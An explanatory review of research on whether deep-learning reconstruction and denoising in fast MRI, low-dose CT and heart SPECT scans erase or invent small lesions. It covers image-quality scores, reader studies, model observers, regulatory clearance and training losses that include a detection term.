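| U-Net, a network that cleans the image | 69 | 42 |
| VarNet, a network with a built-in correction step | 88 | 75 |

VarNet was the best of the four, yet sensitivity on its images was only 43% at fourfold and 37% at eightfold acceleration. At fourfold, SSIM was no higher for image slices with a detected tear than for slices with a missed one.

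These figures probably overstate how many tears VarNet erased. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the detector on images VarNet reconstructed at fourfold acceleration, it found 137 of the 205 tears in such images, almost as many as the original detector had found on complete scans. It also raised fewer false alarms, 57 instead of 77. Much of the evidence that seemed lost was evidently still in the images, in a form the original detector didn't recognize. Zhao and colleagues are more cautious about this result, because a detector trained on images that have already lost some tears may learn to report tears where none are visible. They didn't repeat the retraining at eightfold acceleration, so the cause of the larger drop there is still unclear.

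Dutch researchers ran a similar test in 2024 on prostate scans from 1,535 men, reserving 306 of the men for the final evaluation. They simulated fast scans by removing frequencies from finished images. At fourfold acceleration, a network raised SSIM from 0.68 to 0.78 but did not clearly improve detection of probable cancers. On a detection score with a maximum of 2.4, the complete scans reached 1.58, the network's images 1.33 and the unrepaired images 1.29. Chance could explain the difference between the last two scores.

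Counted by patient, the fast scans caused more false alarms. At the chosen threshold, specificity fell from 75% on the complete scans to 54% on the network's fourfold images, while sensitivity stayed at 84%. The researchers chose not to retrain their detector because radiologists don't retrain for each new scanning technique either. But a radiologist who compared 30 pairs of complete and fast scans agreed only weakly with the detector about which ones had changed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.2 at fourfold and 0.4 at eightfold. A drop in a program's performance therefore doesn't directly measure how many diagnoses people would miss.

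### Playing-card symbols in a brain scan

Researchers can avoid the detector by using a planted-anomaly test, in which they insert a known feature into the input and look for it in the output. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to medical images, computed the measurements and ran six reconstruction networks on them, four for MRI and two for CT. They also ran a conventional method on the same measurements to check whether the data still contained the symbols.

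A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses removed every symbol. An MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly, and another called MRI-VN blurred them somewhat. A third, Deep MRI, kept them clearly visible, although its training data contained no letters or card symbols and it received only 25% of the data instead of its usual 33%. A network can therefore preserve unfamiliar features, and its design and training make a large difference.

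Deep MRI also produced severe distortions when an image was changed in ways almost invisible to the eye. Antun and colleagues found these changes by searching for the tiny change that would most damage the reconstruction. A similar search on a network called AUTOMAP found changes that made a heart symbol in a brain scan fade and finally vanish. The conventional method kept the heart throughout, so the measurements still contained evidence of it. Some networks also produced worse images when they received more data than in training.

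A computer had to search for these harmful changes, and they may never occur in a hospital scan. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that large trials might show such failures to be rare. Gottschling and colleagues (2025) give reasons not to dismiss them. In one of their experiments with Deep MRI, ordinary random noise created a false dark area, and in one case they drew the noise only once and didn't select it for its effect.

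They also explain why accuracy and stability can conflict. Suppose two brains differ by an amount d, say because one has a lesion, but their measurements differ by only a small amount η. A network reconstructs each brain with an error of at most δ. Its two outputs must then differ by at least d − 2δ, so it magnifies the change in the measurements by a factor of at least

(d − 2δ) / η.

With d = 10, δ = 1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 80. If a network reconstructs both brains accurately, its output must change sharply when the data changes by 0.1, so noise of that size could make it remove a real lesion or add a false one. A stable network avoids these jumps but gets at least one of the two brains wrong, for example by always showing the healthy brain and erasing the lesion.

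The argument applies to lesions that barely affect the measurements. If the lesion changed them by 5 instead of 0.1, the factor would be at least 1.6, which is harmless. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that in some cases a network can be more accurate than conventional methods only if it is less stable, and that the instability grows with the gain in accuracy. A developer who improves the average score by recovering barely measured details may therefore make the scanner less reliable for those details.

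### Maps of what the prior added

An ordinary error map subtracts the true image from the reconstruction. It mixes mistakes caused by the prior with those caused by noise or by a faulty model of the scanner. Bhadra and colleagues separate them with two hallucination maps, which use the split between the measured part and the null space. For a true image x, measurements y and a reconstruction x̂, the maps are

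measured part: A⁺A x̂ − A⁺y

null space: (I − A⁺A)(x̂ − x).

The upper map compares the reconstruction with what the measurements alone support, and only the lower map requires the true image. In simulated scans, some false structures appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map. These structures came from an error in the simulated measurements, so a better prior would not have removed them.

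When reconstructing children's brains, the network trained on adult brains lost its advantage over a similar network that had not learned from any training images. In the regions marked as badly wrong in the null-space maps, the trained network's median SSIM was 0.84 for adults and 0.75 for children, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 for the untrained network.

The method has two weaknesses as a test for erased lesions. First, the null-space map is by definition zero wherever the reconstruction contains nothing in the null space. In the two-pixel example, a program that returns 7 and 7 for true values of 9 and 5 would have a blank map, even though it has lost the tumour's position. Exact zeros are unusual in a real network's output, so this matters more in principle than in practice. Second, to find coherent structures, Bhadra and colleagues discarded marked regions of fewer than 100 pixels, which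 could include a small lesion about ten pixels across. They present these settings only as an example, and a search for tiny strokes would need different ones.

Outsiders can rarely compute even the upper map for a hospital scanner. Mai and colleagues explain that commercial systems export finished images and usually keep the raw measurements and coil information inside the machine.

### How little a lost stroke changes PSNR

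Researchers therefore rely mainly on scores such as PSNR, and Mai and colleagues derive how much PSNR changes when a reconstruction erases a lesion. Let f be the lesion's share of the brain's volume. Let r be the mean squared error inside the lesion divided by the mean squared error outside it. (This r has nothing to do with the one in the shrinkage formula.) If the error outside is E, the error over the whole brain is the weighted average

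f · rE + (1 − f) · E = E · [1 + f(r − 1)].

Before the erasure, suppose the error is the same everywhere, so the average is E. Subtracting one PSNR from the other cancels the peak value and E, so the size of the drop is

change in PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) decibels.

An infarct is an area of tissue killed by a stroke. One with a volume of 100 mm³ is about 6 mm across. In a brain of 1.4 litres, or 1.4 million mm³, f is 0.000071. Mai and colleagues assume r = 100, meaning that the typical error inside the erased infarct is ten times the error elsewhere. Then f(r − 1) is 0.0071, which gives the drop of 0.03 decibels mentioned earlier. For an infarct of 500 mm³, the drop would be about 0.15 decibels.

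A drop of 0.03 decibels is just visible in a score printed to two decimal places, but rival methods usually differ by more. In the 2019 knee competition, the scores of the four finalists at fourfold acceleration differed by up to 0.19 decibels. Averaging over patients makes the drop even harder to see. If one patient in a hundred has such an infarct and the network erases it, the average score falls by 0.0003 decibels.

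The result depends heavily on r, which is assumed, not measured. Suppose the usual error is 1% of the peak brightness. Then r = 100 describes an infarct that differs from normal tissue by 10% of the peak. If it differed by 30%, r would be 900 and the drop would be 0.27 decibels, nine times as large. Even a drop of that size wouldn't show that a lesion was missing, because slightly more noise across the whole image would lower the score by the same amount. Mai and colleagues suggest that authors who claim their methods preserve small lesions should report, next to the PSNR, how much it would change if the smallest such lesion disappeared, which they can calculate without new data.

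### Few studies compare scores with readers

If PSNR and SSIM can miss a lost lesion, researchers need to know how closely these scores follow doctors' judgements, but Mai and colleagues found little evidence on this. They searched seven databases in July 2026 and identified 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and its failures. Only 18 (6.8%) recorded both a fidelity score such as PSNR and an assessment by human readers on the same data. None reported a correlation between such a score and radiologists' diagnostic assessments, and none used a model observer, a mathematical detector that stands in for a human reader.

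The figure of 18 is a minimum and may be far too low, because the reviewers took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and index terms, and many papers mention PSNR only in the main text. They confirmed human readers in 57 studies but recorded no fidelity score for 39 of these, a result they call implausible. If all 57 had reported one, the share would be 22% instead of 7%. Mai and colleagues write that correcting this error could only widen the gap they found, but more studies with both measures would narrow it.

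The studies name eleven public data sets, none of which was assembled to cover fresh strokes or bleeding in the brain. Collections of stroke scans exist, but they contain finished images without the raw measurements needed to test reconstruction. The expert labels for the fastMRI brain scans include small infarcts but don't say whether they are new or old, and they have no category for bleeding. A network can therefore rank first on every public leaderboard without having been tested on small, urgent lesions.

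The groups that could fix this have different resources. Engineers have raw data and often publish their code, while hospital researchers have patients with acute disease and radiologists to read the scans. Only 13 of the 263 studies both released code and used human readers. Readers were also scarce in studies of generative methods, where the risk of invented or altered tissue was best known. Of these 80 studies, 31 recorded hallucination or instability as a problem, but only 9 included a reader assessment.

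### Reader studies of fast scans

Radiologists who tested fast scans have often reported good results. Muckley and colleagues cite earlier work that found knee scans accelerated fourfold to be clinically interchangeable with complete ones. In a study that Mai and colleagues summarize, neuroradiologists considered 65 of 69 brain scans good enough for possible screening at accelerations of up to fourteenfold, though full diagnosis required slower scans. A large trial of a commercial tool for enhancing finished images found that lesions became easier to see, but it covered only one type of scan, and several of its authors worked with the tool's manufacturer.

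Commercial products also run more slowly than the systems in the early competitions, typically at two to four times normal speed. In 2025, a group of radiologists surveyed 93 studies of such products, covering about 12,000 patients, and judged that lost or invented lesions are probably rare at the recommended settings. But only 27 of the studies clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. In one of these, which covered 94 brain metastases in 33 patients, readers found 92% of the metastases on the fast scans and were more likely to miss faint ones smaller than 4 mm. The survey also shows a patient whose small white-matter lesions became harder to see at roughly fivefold acceleration.

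The comparison of two-minute and ten-minute brain scans, mentioned earlier as an example of an unclear cause, has similar strengths and limits. It comes from a hospital study that Mai and colleagues summarize. The two radiologists, who didn't know which scan they were reading, agreed on the main diagnosis in all but one of the 66 pairs and rated the scans' overall diagnostic quality about the same. They preferred the long scan for its lower noise and distortion, and the short one because patients had moved less. Movement can also hide a lesion, and some patients can't lie still for ten minutes.

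The exception was the possible small stroke that looked fainter on the fast scan. One such case in 66 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 12. The risk to small lesions should also be calculated only among patients who had one, and most of the 66 may not have. If only ten did, the rate in this study would be one in ten. The slices also differed between the two scans, so the network may not have weakened any lesions.

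Nobody can yet fill this gap from the published literature. Mai and colleagues counted what researchers had measured, not how well the methods performed, and they state that their review doesn't estimate how often reconstruction systems in use erase lesions. An estimate would require many patients with small lesions confirmed another way, such as by a second type of scan or a follow-up examination, and readers who look for those lesions on the fast images without knowing where they are.

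## Low-dose CT and small liver tumours

Unlike a fast MRI scan, a low-dose CT scan takes all its measurements, but each one is noisier. In several studies of the liver, deep-learning software made low-dose CT images look at least as clean as full-dose ones, yet radiologists found fewer small tumours in them. When researchers processed the same low-dose scans without deep learning, radiologists usually found no more tumours than in the deep-learning versions, so the software probably didn't remove most of the missed tumours.

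### Fewer photons, more noise

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and counts the photons that reach the detectors on the other side. Photons arrive at random, so a count typically varies by the square root of its average. If a detector receives 10,000 photons on average, its count varies by about 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose, it receives 2,500 and the count varies by about 50, or 2%, so the relative noise doubles.

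Doctors still want to use less radiation because it slightly raises the risk of cancer. Patients with liver metastases (tumours that have spread from another organ) need many scans. According to *First Results of a New Deep Learning Reconstruction Algorithm on Image Quality*, their total dose sometimes exceeds 100 millisieverts, several decades' worth of natural background radiation. These tumours are also among the hardest to see at low doses, because they are often only slightly darker than the liver around them.

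Filtered back projection, the traditional method of computing a CT image, works directly from the counts, so their noise carries over into the image. Iterative reconstruction, on sale since 2009, repeatedly corrects a draft image using a model of the noise. Szczykutowicz, Nett and colleagues (2021), in *Protocol Optimization Considerations for Implementing Deep Learning CT Reconstruction*, note that the iterative method reduced noise by about 75% in early tests on containers of water. But when hospitals combined it with large dose cuts, lesions became harder to detect in routine abdominal scans.

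Deep-learning reconstruction uses a network trained on high-quality scans to produce clean images. GE HealthCare trained its product, TrueFidelity, on filtered back projection images of patients and of phantoms, which are test objects that imitate the body. Canon trained AiCE on patient images reconstructed with an advanced iterative method.

Lower noise in each pixel doesn't necessarily make a tumour easier to detect. Suppose a tumour is 20 Hounsfield units darker than the liver and covers 16 pixels, each with independent noise of 20 units. Averaging over the tumour reduces the noise to 20/√16 = 5 units, so the tumour stands out by 4 standard deviations. The table shows what happens at a quarter of the dose, and if a program then replaces each block of four pixels with its average.

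| | Noise per pixel | Contrast divided by noise | Tumour stands out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 20 | 1 | 4 standard deviations |
| Quarter dose | 40 | 0.5 | 2 standard deviations |
| Quarter dose, smoothed | 20 | 1 | 2 standard deviations |

The smoothed image has the same noise and contrast-to-noise ratio as the full-dose image, but only half the evidence for the tumour. Small tumours disappear first. A four-pixel tumour stands out by 2 standard deviations at full dose but only 1 at a quarter of the dose. A trained network is far more sophisticated than block averaging and may make the remaining evidence easier for a person to see, but it can't replace the information lost because fewer photons reached the detector.

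### Forty-four patients scanned at three doses

*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 44 patients with known liver metastases. Each patient had a standard-dose scan and then two more at, on average, 54% and 36% of that dose, all during the same injection of contrast agent. The researchers reconstructed every scan twice, once with a conventional iterative method and once with TrueFidelity at its highest strength.

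Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, searched the images in random order without knowing the dose or the method. A third used the standard-dose scans and all of each patient's earlier and later imaging to list the actual lesions. The list contained 348 lesions of at most 20 mm, including 297 metastases and 51 benign lesions. A lesion counted as detected if either of the first two radiologists marked it with at least moderate confidence.

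| Dose | Reconstruction | Noise in the liver (Hounsfield units) | Lesions of at most 10 mm found, out of 233 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | conventional | 11.2 | 185 (79.4%) |
| Standard | deep learning | 7.0 | 184 (79.0%) |
| Medium | conventional | 13.5 | 130 (55.8%) |
| Medium | deep learning | 8.1 | 128 (54.9%) |
| Low | conventional | 15.4 | 102 (43.8%) |
| Low | deep learning | 8.8 | 105 (45.1%) |

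Deep learning was clearly better by the usual image measures. Noise was 40.3% lower on average, and the contrast-to-noise ratio was 67.0% higher. But the second figure follows almost entirely from the first. The researchers calculated the ratio without using any tumours, by dividing the difference in brightness between the liver and the back muscles by the noise. The choice of method hardly changed the brightness, so the drop in noise alone would multiply the ratio by 1/0.597, an increase of about 67%.

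The low-dose deep-learning images had less noise than the standard-dose conventional ones (8.8 against 11.2 units), but the radiologists found only 105 small lesions in them, compared with 185 in the conventional images. At 36% of the dose, the noise in the photon counts rises by about two thirds, but the noise in the deep-learning images rose by only a quarter. Radiologists normally recognize a weak scan by its grain, so they may not notice when a smooth image is missing evidence.

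The readers' behaviour gave little warning either. False alarms didn't increase at lower doses and stayed between 15 and 25 in all six conditions. Agreement between the two readers improved on the deep-learning images, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 at the standard dose to 0.69 at the low dose, because they increasingly overlooked the same lesions. Of the 348 lesions, both readers missed the same 59 at the standard dose and the same 143 at the low dose. A second opinion on the same images would have recovered few of these. Lesions over 10 mm were much less likely to be missed. Readers detected 90.4% of them on standard-dose conventional images and 87.0% on low-dose deep-learning images, a difference that chance could explain.

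### The conventional method missed them too

The study doesn't show that the network erased tumours. If the network had deleted many that the scan still showed, the readers should have found more tumours on the conventional images from the same scan, but across all lesions and doses the odds of detection were 1.11 times as high with deep learning (95% interval 0.82 to 1.49). The simplest explanation for the missed tumours is the first of the three causes described earlier, that the instrument never measured the signal well enough.

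The comparison is limited because iterative reconstruction also suppresses noise and could have hidden the same lesions. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Is it possible to use low-dose deep learning reconstruction*, partly addressed this by including filtered back projection. They found no significant difference in lesion detection between the three methods at the same dose.

Deep learning may still erase some of the smallest lesions. Of the 64 lesions no larger than 5 mm in the study by Njølstad and colleagues, readers found slightly fewer with deep learning at every dose: 42 instead of 43, 29 instead of 32, and 16 instead of 21. Differences this small are weak evidence, but a network that smooths too strongly would probably remove the smallest lesions first.

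The effect of the dose itself is also a little uncertain, because the lower-dose scans came after the standard one, when the contrast agent was already fading. The liver was about 6 Hounsfield units darker by then, so dark lesions stood out less. This can't explain the whole drop in detection, because the number of small lesions found with deep learning still fell from 128 at the medium dose to 105 at the low dose, though the liver's brightness differed by only 0.7 units between them. Using the standard-dose scans to compile the list of true lesions may also have favoured that dose.

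### Larger savings and smaller lesions

Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, had found a similar conflict between image quality and detection. They scanned 51 patients with colorectal cancer twice in one breath hold, once at the standard dose with filtered back projection and once at a 65% lower dose with deep learning reconstruction. Three radiologists rated the low-dose images better. The contrast-to-noise ratio, this time measured on the metastases, was also higher, at 3.9 compared with 3.5. But the radiologists detected only 47 of the 65 lesions 5 mm or smaller, compared with 63 on the standard images. They were also less confident about the lesions they saw, and the share they classified correctly fell from 80% to 67%.

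This study had no low-dose images without deep learning, so it can't separate the effect of the network from that of the dose. Its reduced dose, measured as the scanner's X-ray output, was 12.2 milligrays, close to the 14.2 that Njølstad and colleagues used as their standard. A percentage reduction in dose is therefore hard to interpret without the starting dose.

Lyu and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding from 154 patients with 305 lesions that deep learning allows the dose to be halved. Each patient had one scan at full dose and another at 70%, 50% or 30% of that dose. The researchers decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.10 on a detection score with a maximum of 1. For lesions under 1 cm, the score fell from 0.898 at full dose with the iterative method to 0.844 at half dose with deep learning, which met this standard. The drop at 30% of the dose, from 0.892 to 0.769,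 was too large to meet it.

Reduced-dose scans can pass this kind of test despite a real loss. The average score for small lesions was lower at all three reduced doses, and the half-dose result is statistically compatible with a drop of 0.08. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends partly on how much loss the researchers were willing to accept. One researcher worked for GE HealthCare, which makes the software, and the first author had held a GE fellowship.

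Deep learning can also help readers see lesions that the scan has recorded. In *Ultra-low-dose hepatic computed tomography*, Hou, Feng and colleagues tested deep-learning software at 73% less than the standard dose. The software came from Neusoft, a Chinese manufacturer that employs one of the researchers. Readers found 42 of the 54 lesions under 5 mm with deep learning, and 31 with iterative reconstruction of the same scans. Detection with deep learning was still significantly worse than at the standard dose.

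Deep learning reconstruction can also help readers when the dose is unchanged. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* (Kanan, Pereira and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists counted metastases in 121 patients, up to ten in each. The more experienced one counted 733 with high-strength deep learning reconstruction and 686 with iterative reconstruction. The other counted 686 and 673, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers didn't verify all the additional findings, so some may have been false alarms. But in ten patients both readers found more with deep learning, and further checks confirmed 14 metastases, with a median size of 7 mm, that they had missed on the iterative images.

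There was also one confirmed case in the other direction, an 11 mm metastasis that both readers saw on the iterative image but missed on the deep-learning image. A later MRI scan showed that it had grown. This is the closest any of these studies comes to demonstrating anomaly erasure, since both images came from the same measurements. But the network may only have made the lesion harder to see, as it was still visible in a magnified view of the deep-learning image.

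### Discs in a plastic liver

Phantom studies often suggest that deep learning permits much larger dose cuts. The Oslo group ran one before its patient study. In *Low-contrast detectability and potential for radiation dose reduction* (2022), Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues scanned a plastic abdomen at five doses and asked 20 readers to choose which of two cropped images contained artificial lesions. They fitted a curve to the results, starting at 50% correct for guessing, and estimated that deep learning could match the iterative method at a dose 42% lower on average. In patients, using the same software at the same strength and cutting the dose by 46% reduced the number of small lesions found from 185 to 128.

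In the phantom study, a reader choosing between two cropped images knows that one contains a lesion and doesn't have to search for it, whereas a radiologist has to search an entire liver that may contain many lesions or none. The phantom's plastic background is uniform, so a network can smooth it without removing real detail. In a real liver, vessels, bile ducts and patches of fat can look like tumours, and these caused many of the false alarms in the patient study. TrueFidelity's training data also included phantoms, which may have given it an advantage on them.

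Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024) made the task more realistic in *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*. They printed nine neck phantoms from a patient's scan, eight of them with a faint lesion 1 cm across, and asked 13 radiologists to search for it. The AUROC was 0.724 with deep learning, 0.696 with iterative reconstruction and 0.671 with filtered back projection. With deep learning, a tenfold change in dose had no consistent effect.

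Here the surrounding anatomy probably limited detection more than noise did, so removing noise helped only a little. The result is similar to the one for liver lesions over 10 mm, where dose had little effect. The phantoms contained no smaller lesions, so the result is not evidence that the same holds for them.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators also rely heavily on phantoms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers manufacturers a test of how well a model observer detects four faint discs, 3 to 10 mm across, at known positions in a uniform phantom. Manufacturers can use it to estimate how far they can lower the dose with their software. But the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* warns that the resulting figure "does not transfer directly to clinical tasks on specific patients".

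Some critics want the test withdrawn. PEER, an American group that supports public employees, calls the underlying model observer unfalsifiable and unreliable in its *Information Quality Act Demand for Correction* (2025), which it filed for itself and an FDA scientist. PEER followed this with an *Information Quality Act Request for Reconsideration* (2026).

The evidence for individual products also mostly concerns image quality. In April 2019, TrueFidelity became the first deep-learning CT reconstruction to receive FDA clearance. The FDA based its decision on laboratory tests and a study of 60 past cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

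A more recent example is SubtleHD-CT, which cleans finished CT images from any manufacturer's scanner. FDA (2026) cleared it as substantially equivalent to an existing product. The manufacturer measured its performance only on phantoms, with simulated targets in place of real abnormalities. It also ran a reader study on patient scans, covering 270 cases according to Innolitics' *K254120* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the FDA file. The stated aim was to show better image quality, but in the liver studies better image quality did not guarantee that readers found small tumours.

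Research on patients hasn't yet filled this gap. In a September review, *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Qurashi (2026) describes the evidence on diagnostic accuracy as limited and often confined to one hospital or manufacturer, and warns that strong settings or very low doses may suppress subtle findings. In *Optimization of hypovascular liver lesion detectability in dual-energy CT*, Gulizia, Dromain and colleagues (2026) used a phantom to investigate whether deep learning could reduce the amount of contrast agent patients need.

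One safeguard in the FDA summary for SubtleHD-CT is that radiologists should interpret the cleaned image alongside the original. This could reveal a tumour that the software has made fainter, like the 11 mm metastasis that readers saw only on the iterative image. Comparing the images wouldn't help with most of the small lesions that Njølstad's readers missed at low doses, because they missed about as many with either method. Finding those would require a higher dose or another kind of scan.

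## Heart scans in which a cleaner image does not help detection

In the liver studies, deep learning made CT images much cleaner, but radiologists usually found about as many tumours without it at the same dose. Researchers working on heart scans saw a similar mismatch and investigated it with model observers, which are programs that can evaluate thousands of images. The researchers found that their networks removed part of the abnormality along with the noise. Newer networks are trained on detection as well as image similarity, which has recovered some of the loss.

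The scans are SPECT (single-photon emission computed tomography) images of blood flow in the heart muscle. A patient receives an injection of a radioactive tracer, a camera moves around the chest counting the photons the tracer emits, and a program computes a three-dimensional image from the counts. Muscle with a poor blood supply takes up less tracer, so it appears as a dim patch, called a perfusion defect. A smaller dose of tracer would expose patients to less radiation, and a shorter scan would be easier for them, since they have to keep still for 12 to 20 minutes. But either change reduces the number of photons counted and makes the image noisier.

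### A mathematical reader

In *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023) simulated 4,800 patients with varied bodies and hearts and gave half of them one of four kinds of defect. They simulated each scan at the normal dose and at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of it. For every combination of dose and defect, they trained a network to turn low-dose images into normal-dose ones by minimizing squared error.

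Their model observer, a channelized Hotelling observer, tests for a defect as follows:

1. It cuts a square of 32 by 32 pixels out of a slice through the heart, centred on the place where the defect is or would be.
2. Five filters, or channels, measure how strongly the square contains different bands of spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine. Human vision seems to work through similar channels.
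3. From images with known answers, the observer learns how much a defect changes these five numbers on average and how much they vary anyway.
4. It combines the numbers into one score, with most weight on those that a defect changes a lot and that otherwise vary little.
5. Comparing the scores of images with and without a defect, at every possible threshold, gives the AUROC.

According to Yu and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that this observer performs much like human readers on heart scans with about a tenth of the normal counts. But its task is easier than a doctor's because it is given the location and type of the possible defect.

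The observer's performance depends on its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the five numbers are recombined into components that vary independently of one another,

SNR² = d₁²/v₁ + d₂²/v₂ + … + d₅²/v₅,

where each d is the average change that a defect makes to a component and each v is that component's variance. When the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an SNR of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.50 and an SNR of 1 gives 0.76.

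A denoiser lowers v, which helps detection, but it can also lower d. Suppose a defect changes one component by 10 units and that component's standard deviation is also 10, so the SNR is 1. If a network halves the standard deviation to 5 but shrinks the defect's effect to 4, the SNR falls to 0.8 and the AUROC to 0.71, so the defect is harder to detect even though the image has half the noise.

### The limit on what processing can add

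An ideal observer is a theoretical detector that uses the exact probability of every possible image with and without a defect. It bases its decision on the ratio of the two probabilities, and no other detector can do better. Denoising the image first can't improve its decisions, a limit that follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory. The observer could already run the denoiser as a step in its own analysis, so if denoising helped, the observer would not have been ideal. Denoising can make its decisions worse when a network turns several different noisy images into the same clean one, because this discards the information that distinguished them.

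Denoising can help people because they are not ideal observers. In the earlier CT example, a tumour covered 16 pixels and differed from the liver by as much as the noise in one pixel. An observer that looks at only one pixel has an SNR of 1. If a program first averages the 16 pixels, the same observer has an SNR of 4 and an AUROC of almost 1. An ideal observer gains nothing from this step because it already averages the pixels. Whether a denoiser helps therefore depends on how much evidence the viewer was failing to use and how much the network destroys.

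### Better scores without better detection

In the simulated heart scans, denoising significantly improved SSIM and RMSE (the root mean squared error, which ranks images in the same order as PSNR) at every dose and for every kind of defect. It did not significantly change the AUROC in any case. The networks reduced the noise, but they also reduced the average difference between hearts with and without a defect. The observer's SNR fell for all four kinds of defect.

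In some images at 20% of the normal dose, denoising removed defects that had been visible in the noisy versions, which is anomaly erasure in the strict sense. In other patients, the network added a defect to a healthy heart. Rarity probably didn't cause the lost defects, since half of the simulated patients had defects and each network was trained on the kind of defect it was later tested on. Shrinkage toward the average, which grows stronger with noise, could alone explain the losses.

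Human readers didn't benefit either in *Observer studies of image quality* (Pretorius, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The study used scans from 156 patients with normal hearts, with artificial defects inserted into half of them. At the reduced doses tested, deep learning gave readers no better AUROC than a well-tuned Gaussian filter, which blends each point with its neighbours.

Denoising has also improved detection. In *Improving detection accuracy of perfusion defect in standard dose SPECT-myocardial perfusion imaging*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that denoising full-dose scans raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88. Their observer was a program that scores how much of the heart muscle lacks blood. Such a program is a limited observer, so this result doesn't conflict with the theorem. A full-dose scan also gives the network more evidence to preserve. Because the studies differ in both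 dose and observer, we can't tell which of the two explains their different results.

PET researchers have faced the same question about tumours. In 2021, *Deep learning-based image quality improvement of 18F-fluorodeoxyglucose positron emission tomography* reported clearer images and claimed that deep learning, unlike a Gaussian filter, "only removes noise". Yu and colleagues cite another PET study from that year in which a network replaced a correction that normally requires a CT scan. The network's images were close to the standard ones by PSNR and SSIM, but some lesions were blurred or missing.

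### Small signals and deep networks

In *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022) simulated round bright spots on a random, lumpy background to find out which signals denoising harms most. The spots were 10 to 30 mm across and had four levels of contrast. At 20% of the normal counts, denoising reduced the RMSE from 0.056 to 0.030 and raised SSIM from 0.40 to 0.77. But the AUROC for detecting the spots fell from 0.805 to 0.665, and detection did not improve for any combination of size and contrast.

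At the highest contrast, the smaller the spot, the more it lost. The paper suggests that the network may act as a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and blurs fine detail. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The spots were also simpler than real heart defects, which are dim patches in a thin, curved wall.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, had already found that small signals are more vulnerable and that a deeper denoiser makes detection worse, though not significantly for their largest signal. They attribute the effect of size to the squared-error loss used in training, which counts every pixel equally and so gives large signals more influence.

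On the simulated images, increasing the number of layers from 3 to 13 lowered the RMSE from 13.1 to 11.5 and raised SSIM from 0.937 to 0.954. But detection got worse for an approximation of the ideal observer and for the Hotelling observer, the best detector that only adds up weighted pixel values. A model observer designed to imitate people also did worse on denoised images than on noisy ones, but the number of layers made little difference. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that deeper networks make detection worse for doctors.

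Li and colleagues used a simplified network with only linear layers to trace where the information disappeared. In the 15-layer version, the AUROC stayed at 0.638 through the inner layers and dropped to 0.616 at the last layer, which merges 32 filtered versions of the image into one. Many different sets of 32 versions produce the same merged image, so this step has a null space, much like a scanner that skips measurements.

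They also found that denoising helped a shallow neural-network observer, which did better on images from a three-layer denoiser than on the noisy originals. The benefit disappeared when either network was made deeper. The theory predicts this if a deeper observer already uses most of the evidence, or if a deeper denoiser destroys more of it.

### Adding detection to the loss

If squared error lets a network discard what a detector needs, the training can penalize that loss directly. Task-informed training uses a hybrid loss,

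L = (1 − w) · L_image + w · L_detection,

where L_image is usually the squared error, L_detection measures how badly a detector performs on the denoised image, and w, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

*On the impact of incorporating task-information in learning-based image denoising* (Li, Li and Anastasio, 2022) tested this on simulated low-dose CT images of lung nodules. A small detector was attached to an already trained denoiser, and the two were trained together, with updates only to the detector and the denoiser's last few layers, where the earlier study had located the loss. In one version, L_detection was the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer, "nodule" or "no nodule".

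Setting w to 0.7 and retraining three layers improved detection greatly and hardly changed the RMSE, which rose from 1.34 to 1.36. Raising w to 0.99 improved detection further, but the RMSE rose to 2.11, SSIM fell from 0.942 to 0.876 and the images became visibly blurrier.

A denoiser trained together with a detector may learn to help that detector rather than a person. The model observer that imitates human vision improved greatly with only one of the two detectors tested, and only when w was high.

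Rahman, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *DEMIST*, dealt with this by building the channels of a human-like observer into the loss for heart SPECT. Leaving out the averaging factors, it is

L = ‖f − f̂‖² + λ · ‖Uᵀ(f − f̂)‖²,

where f is the normal-dose image, f̂ is the denoised one, U holds the channels centred on the defect, and λ is the weight of the detection term. Erasing a small defect barely changes the left-hand term, just as it barely changes PSNR. The right-hand term compares only the channel values in slices around the defect, where erasing it makes a large difference.

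Rahman and colleagues used scans from 338 patients with normal hearts and inserted artificial defects into them. At all three reduced doses, their method gave a significantly higher AUROC than both the noisy images and an ordinary denoiser with λ set to zero. The RMSE would not have revealed this advantage:

| Dose, compared with normal | RMSE without denoising | RMSE with ordinary denoiser | RMSE with DEMIST |
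|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 6.87 | 5.00 | 5.58 |
| 12.5% | 4.81 | 4.10 | 4.01 |
| 25% | 3.16 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

The detection term made the images less similar to the normal-dose ones only at the lowest dose. Both denoisers reduced the noise, but in the cases the researchers analysed, only DEMIST preserved the average difference between hearts with and without a defect. Detection was still worse than at the normal dose, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lost information may be impossible to recover.

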